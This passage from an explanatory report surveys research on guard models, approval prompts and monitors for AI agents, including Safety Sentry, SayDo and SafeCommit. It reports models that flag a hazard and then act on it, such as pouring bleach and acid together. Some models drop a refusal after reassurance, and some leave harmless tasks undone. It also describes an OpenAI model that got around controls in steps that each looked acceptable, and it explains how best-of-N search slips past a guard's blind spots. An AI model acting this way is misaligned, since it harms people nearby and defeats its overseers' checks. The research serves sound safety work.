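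Automated review also reduces prompts. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. That figure doesn't measure whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who were asked every time, but approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they were shown.

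### Execute, ask or refuse

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a small guard model to choose whether to execute a proposed action, ask the user or refuse. The model should execute actions such as writing to a scratch file, ask when an action's target or purpose is unclear, and refuse actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants.

The model gives each choice a probability: p(E) for execute, p(A) for ask and p(R) for refuse. If refusal has the highest probability, the guard refuses. Otherwise it calculates

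q = p(E) / (p(E) + p(A))

and executes the action if q is at least some threshold t. If not, it asks. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then q is 0.625, so the guard executes the action at t = 0.5 but asks at t = 0.68. An operator can therefore make the guard more cautious without retraining it. In the tests, the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a customer-support system.

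The training and test data contained 9,203 agent steps. On the test set, with t = 0.68, the results were:

| Guard | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked | Harmful actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on examples labelled the same way as the test, while the other models received only instructions. On an email service it had never seen, its overall accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also asked unnecessarily 16.5% of the time. About a third of the test actions called for a question, far more than in routine coding, where even a 5% rate of unnecessary questions would produce many prompts.

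The guard can also consider the user's stated preferences, such as a wish to confirm every irreversible change. Two language models supplied the correct answers for the tests, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the test set. No users responded to the guard's questions, so the results show how well it decides when to ask, but not whether asking prevents harm. If users approved overreach as often as the people in Yan's experiment who were asked every time, about two-fifths of the overreaching actions the guard referred to them would still run.

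### Why overrides make poor training labels

A user who approves a flagged action may have understood it and wanted it, or may have been tired, in a hurry or unable to tell what the command did. The recorded click is the same in each case. Salerno and colleagues therefore caution against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference. The same ambiguity would make the labels unreliable if developers trained a check on users' decisions, treating approved actions as safe and denied ones as hazardous.

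Participants in Yan's experiment sometimes approved actions that conflicted with their earlier preferences. Before the simulated day began, they said how they would want an assistant to handle various actions. People in the rules group later saw prompts for 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the records don't show which ones did.

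Denials are unreliable labels too. If one action in 100 were overreach and users behaved like the people who were asked every time, only about one denial in eleven would concern overreach. The rest would block actions that the task required. A guard trained on these decisions could learn to block useful work as well as allow overreach.

Broad overrides further distort the data on users' decisions. Once a user allows every Python command, the system stops recording that user's decisions about Python commands, including dangerous ones. Users who switch off the check provide no decisions. The remaining decisions come disproportionately from people who still tolerate prompts.

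Collecting users' decisions more carefully can help. The user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) warned participants that the agent might collect incorrect or unnecessary data and told them to be careful. This should reduce careless approvals, though people who have just read a warning may be stricter than they would be at work. Developers could also ask users afterwards whether they were happy with what the agent did, as Yan did at the end of the simulated day.

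Yan suggests that when a user repeatedly approves similar actions, the system could propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm or reject. For example, after the user approves several messages to the same colleague, the system could offer to allow messages to that person but still ask about new recipients.

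## When does the hazard score itself fail?

The rule derived earlier blocks an action when p > b/(b + c). The probability of harm, p, should depend only on the action and the evidence about it. The losses from a false alarm and a miss, b and c, should affect only the threshold. If a language model receives the evidence and the losses in one prompt, its estimate of p may depend on the losses too.

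### Probabilities that move with the costs

Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this on code review. For each of 360 problems in public software projects, they collected two patches (proposed code changes), one that had passed an automated test and one that had failed it. Four models read the 720 patches, along with a warning or an all-clear from a separate monitor model. The four models estimated the probability that each patch would fail and decided whether to accept it.

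The main comparison used 400 of the patches and two versions of the prompt. The first version penalised both kinds of error equally, so the threshold for rejecting a patch was 50%. The second penalised accepting a bad patch ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, which lowered the threshold to 1/11, or 9.1%. The evidence was identical in both versions, so the stated probabilities should have stayed the same.

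| Model | Average change in stated probability | Change beyond ordinary variation | Loss from the model's decisions | Loss with equal-cost probabilities and the 9.1% threshold applied in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 points | 3.8 points | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 points | 6.8 points | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 15.3 points | 4.9 points | 3.74 | 1.08 |

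Most of the change was ordinary variation, because the models also gave different answers to the same prompt. A smaller test with repeated prompts separated this variation from the rest of the change. For DeepSeek, the remaining 2.0 points could be chance.

In the smaller test, three of the models lowered their probability estimates by an average of 7 to 10 points when bad patches became more harmful, while Grok's average barely changed. Lower estimates are dangerous here because they partly cancel the effect of the lower threshold, which should make the check stricter. Mistral's model often copied the threshold. When it saw an all-clear, it gave the 9.1% threshold as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases, but never did so when the prompt contained the 50% threshold.

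The loss is the average penalty per problem under the ten-to-one rule. Rejecting every patch would give a loss of 1, and all four models did worse. GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate probabilities of the four when the prompt didn't mention penalties, but with a loss of 3.74 it must have accepted at least 27% of the bad patches. Three of the models followed the threshold in 88% to 98% of cases, so most of their bad decisions came from inaccurate probabilities.

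The best response is to ask the model only for a probability and apply the costs in code, much as Safety Sentry applies its threshold after the model answers. The last column of the table approximates this by reusing the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt. The loss fell for every model, but only to about 1, because the code rejected almost everything. A fuller version asked for the risk without mentioning costs and combined it with the monitor's score. It accepted 58% to 68% of patches at equal costs and none at ten to one. Applying the costs separately removes a distortion, but it doesn't make a weak estimate good enough for high-stakes approvals.

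A failed test also differs from a harmful action, and Kudum and colleagues don't claim that safety judges behave the same way. They changed the cost and the printed threshold together, so we can't tell from their study which one affected the estimates.

### Searching past the guard

A guard that works well on single actions can fail when the agent generates many candidates and picks the one with the highest task value. Suppose 20% of candidates are hazardous and the guard misses 17% of those, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode. Each candidate then has a 3.4% chance (0.20 × 0.17) of being hazardous and getting through. With N independent candidates, the chance that at least one hazardous candidate gets through is 1 − 0.966ᴺ.

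| Chance that at least one hazardous candidate gets through | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| Guard with independent misses | 3.4% | 29% | 82% |
| Guard that catches all or none of a task's hazards | 3.4% | 15% | 17% |
| Independent misses, but only 1% of candidates hazardous | 0.2% | 1.7% | 8% |

The table gives the chance of a hazardous action if hazardous shortcuts have the highest task value, as the bulk deletion did in the branch example, because the agent then executes one whenever one is approved. If the agent instead picked at random from the approved candidates, a larger pool wouldn't raise the risk, since only about 4% of approved candidates would be hazardous.

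The third row assumes the guard's misses are completely linked, so that in 17% of tasks it misses every hazardous candidate. Real guards probably fall between the second and third rows. The last row shows the value of training an agent to propose fewer hazards. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, picking the best of N candidates can't create an exploit the agent would never propose, and the chance of finding a rare one depends on N and on how often the agent proposes it.

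#### What the research on reward models adds

Researchers have studied the same effect with *reward models*, which learn to score a language model's answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that, as the number of candidate answers (N) grows, the true quality of the highest-scoring answer first rises and then falls. In 2025, two groups, one led by Huang and the other by Khalaf, gave theoretical explanations of why this should happen when N is large. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work.

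Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the mechanism with a formula. Let u be a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates at that rank. The expected quality of the winner is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

The factor N uᴺ⁻¹ weights each rank. All ranks count equally when there is one candidate, but about half the weight falls on the top 1% when there are 64. If a guard's only fault were that it gave its top 1% of scores to hazardous actions, the agent would choose a hazardous action 1% of the time with one candidate and 47% of the time with 64. The fault would barely show up in a test of the guard's average accuracy.

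Whether quality eventually falls as the pool grows depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve with the same spread for every candidate, a larger pool keeps helping. If a few errors are enormous, the winner eventually becomes no better than a random pick. If the errors are largest for the worst candidates, the winner can be worse than a random pick. A guard may have this last kind of error if it scores ordinary actions accurately but unusual shortcuts badly.

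Such failures were rare in the public collections of real answers that Gui and colleagues tested, and all occurred in code generation. Those collections had 32 answers per question, so they don't show what happens in a larger search. They also measured correctness, not hazard.

Khattar and colleagues did measure safety. Their simulated robot generated N short movements at a time, and a verifier predicted the next five control steps of each. It chose the movement with the best score, half for safety and half for progress on the task. The researchers then put errors into the predictions, either by adding noise of about 10 cm to objects' positions or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. Across 60 tasks, the results were:

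| | 1 candidate | 75 candidates, accurate verifier | 75 candidates, faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a safety violation | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Tasks completed safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |

On average, searching with a faulty verifier was still slightly better than not searching, but most of the safety benefit was lost. In some groups of tasks, the search made safety worse. For the hardest tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the results, so the groups are illustrations, not typical cases.

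A filter didn't solve the problem. The researchers took saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions, removed every movement with a predicted violation and chose the best remaining one. This selected an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. Some of the increase may come from 268 decisions in which all five candidates failed the filter, so it chose nothing. But the filter can't catch a violation that the verifier failed to predict.

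A guard could recognise dangerous tasks but fail to find the safest candidate action within a task. Its test results may not reveal this weakness, because such tests usually mix actions from many tasks. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar problem in a judge whose scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. When the judge chose among four answers to the same question, it achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between questions. Within a question, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons.

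#### Making the search less aggressive

The simplest remedy is to generate fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues estimate a limit from labelled examples and check it on other examples. Developers can also compare candidates side by side, which raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% in Landesberg's best-of-two test.

*Soft selection* picks a candidate at random, favouring those with higher scores, so that one inflated score doesn't decide the outcome. For Khattar and colleagues' robot, it cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2% when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and from 7.8% to 5.2% when the arm responded too weakly. It helped less with noisy positions. Changing the weights on safety and progress gave mixed results. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure set the safety weight to zero, and violations rose slightly.

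*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes more pessimistic scoring, and cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) steers selection away from outputs that the original model would rarely produce. Its method is designed so that performance doesn't fall as N grows. None of these methods removes the need to measure the guard's miss rate on the actions the search selects, which may be much higher than its rate across all candidates.

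### Noticing a hazard and acting anyway

A correct hazard judgment doesn't prevent harm if the planner can ignore it. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on 11 laboratory and household tasks. In each, someone gives a normally harmless instruction that the surroundings make dangerous. For example, the user asks the robot to make a buffer solution from two bottles, but the labels and records show that they contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person.

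Each task came in six forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm, and the information needed to spot the hazard was available in all six. Across the six models, 14% of chat runs included the dangerous action, compared with 47% of runs with the simulated arm.

The average obscures a large difference between open-weight and closed models. The rate rose from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from 12% to 80% for Kimi K3 and from 42% to 90% for Qwen3.8-27B, all of which have publicly available weights. The three closed models showed no measurable rise. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10% in every form, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

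In 73% of the unsafe runs, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. The figure was 90% when the model gave a single answer or plan and 55% when it controlled the robot step by step. In the bleach task, DeepSeek's model reasoned that the mixture would release chlorine gas, poured it anyway and planned to mention the gas in its final report.

If a model declined, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. Models then reversed their refusal in 10% of cases in chat and 22% when controlling the robot. About three-quarters of those reversals came after the operator's first reply, which only offered reassurance. Of Claude Fable 5.2's 152 unsafe runs, 116 followed pushback. The GPT models never reversed a refusal in 1,131 runs with pushback, but they left 19% to 28% of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished.

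These results come from one simulated arm and 11 tasks, with the models set to low reasoning effort. A language model judged the runs without a simulator, and in Alt's check it agreed with a human on 48 of 50 answers. Models also differ in how much of their reasoning developers can see, so the 73% is a rough figure.

The best response is to take the decision away from the planner. Alt suggests a monitor that checks each pour or placement against the records before it happens. Alt also suggests rules for overriding a refusal, such as requiring the operator to acknowledge the specific hazard.

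### When the planner and the guard think alike

Anthropic uses a Claude model to guard Claude agents, and OpenAI's Auto-review uses a GPT model to review Codex. Trębacz and colleagues use a separate agent as the guard because the main one is trained to finish the task and may treat an approval as an obstacle. A separate guard could still fail, because it might favour work it recognises as its own or have learned the same mistakes as the main agent.

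In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied the first problem with ten models. Each model rated the correctness or risk of an action, either in a fresh conversation or in the conversation that had produced it. In one code-review test, fresh ratings ranked a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in its next reply, and to 89% in the same reply. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve a patch that had followed an attacker's hidden instructions.

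The bias came mainly from the model seeing the action as part of its own earlier reply. Telling the model that it had written the action didn't cause the bias by itself, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce it. Scoring the action in a fresh conversation is therefore an easy and effective remedy. Khullar and colleagues also warn that testing a guard on other models' actions can hide the bias.

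A model that scores its own candidate actions in a fresh conversation still has the same knowledge it had when it proposed them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that even the best coding agent tested barely beat chance at telling its own wrong code from its correct code. When told only that a check had failed, the agents repaired between a third and a half of their errors in one round.

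Using a different model doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) studied two agents that triage cases. One was wrong 19.3% of the time and the other 19.7%. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. When the first agent was wrong, the second was also wrong 69% of the time. The agents agreed in 90.6% of the cases in which the system dangerously underestimated the severity, so looking for disagreement would have missed most of them.

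*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap between language models and classifier-like judges that return only probabilities. On graded criteria, the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with people. Sending uncertain cases from one to the other improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. In the code-review study, a combination of reviewers chose the working patch no more often than the best reviewer alone.

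One argument for using similar models comes from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which shows in theory that a monitor running on the agent's own model has no gap in how it interprets the agent's reasoning. The monitor can still fail to report what that reasoning implies.

The triage and grading studies don't measure how often a planner and its guard overlook the same hazardous action. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real overreach by its own agents, so it includes some of this overlap. OpenAI's tests on artificial cases may include less. The safest remedy is probably to give the guard different evidence instead of adding another opinion. For example, a list of the branches a command would delete can correct a mistake that both models share.

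### Harm spread over several steps

Suppose a coding agent backs up a shared branch, deletes the branch and later deletes the backup to free disk space. Deleting the branch looks safe because a backup exists, and deleting an old backup looks like routine tidying. Together, the two deletions destroy the work. A running total of the hazard scores wouldn't help much, because each score is low and the danger comes from the combination.

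A check that considers only whether the next action is allowed can miss where a sequence of actions is heading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for another way to reach its goal, and it sometimes got around controls through steps that each looked acceptable. Persistence also gives an agent more attempts, and so more chances to learn what a check overlooks.

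OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the session after a false alarm. OpenAI also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs, because losing them had contributed to the unwanted actions.

OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. According to OpenAI, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the ones they missed were low in severity. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and describes the first version as deliberately conservative. The model didn't always attempt the same action in a replay, so the test can't show exactly how many of the original incidents the monitor would have stopped.

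Whole-run results can also overstate how well a check that reviews one action at a time catches harmful actions. On the hard version of the MonitoringBench test, Trębacz and colleagues counted Auto-review as successful if it would reject any action in a run, even a harmless one, and it succeeded in 96.1% of runs. At Auto-review's false-positive rate of 0.9%, a run with 100 harmless reviewed actions would have about a 60% chance of at least one rejection.

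A monitor that reads the whole sequence still has to act before the final harmful step. Its verdict is also a model's judgment, and reviewing models can be misled. OpenAI doesn't offer Auto-review as protection against a scheming model, one that strategically hides its aims.

### Acting only when every plausible world is safe

A hazard score can be wrong because the guard relies on one mistaken picture of the situation. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes keeping several pictures, or *worlds*, and allowing an action only if it is safe in all of them. Suppose an agent's memory indicates that a folder holds temporary files. In one world that is still true, but in another the folder now links to shared results. Deleting it is unsafe in the second world, so the agent must first run a harmless check, such as looking up where the folder links. If the check rules out the second world,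 the agent can delete the folder. If no useful check remains, it waits, asks for approval or gives up.

The system chooses which worlds to keep by *conformal calibration*. Each world receives a score for how badly it fits the evidence. The developers take n past cases in which they know the true world, sort the true worlds' scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

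as the cutoff, where α is the accepted risk and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 2,000 cases and α = 5%, the cutoff is the 1,901st score. The agent keeps every world at or below it. If new cases resemble the past ones, the true world is among those kept at least 95% of the time.

If the true world is among those kept, an action that is safe in every kept world is safe in the true one, so the chance of an unsafe action is at most α. If there is also a probability β that the system never proposes the true world, the limit rises to α + β.

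This partly answers the search problem, because the limit depends on whether the system has kept the true world, not on how many candidates the agent tries. But the system also needs a correct way to decide whether an action is safe in a given world. If a fallible guard model decides this, a larger search can again find its mistakes.

The researchers tested SafeCommit only in a simple simulator, with three to six worlds per case and no language model. They set α to 5%:

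| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Check one random world, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

The percentages and the 5% limit are shares of all cases. Without checks, SafeCommit acted in only 47.2% of cases, so about 5.3% of the actions it took were unsafe. When the simulator left out the true world in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. On a real computer, nobody would know how often the system had left out the true world.

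The guarantee also covers only one decision, so the risk accumulates over a long task, as it does with any per-action threshold. Keeping the total risk at 5% over 20 decisions would require a limit of 0.25% on each. Calibration at that level requires at least 399 past cases in which the developers know the true world, and those cases must resemble the agent's current work. Akewar and Ranjan advise recalibrating whenever the tools, users or policies change.
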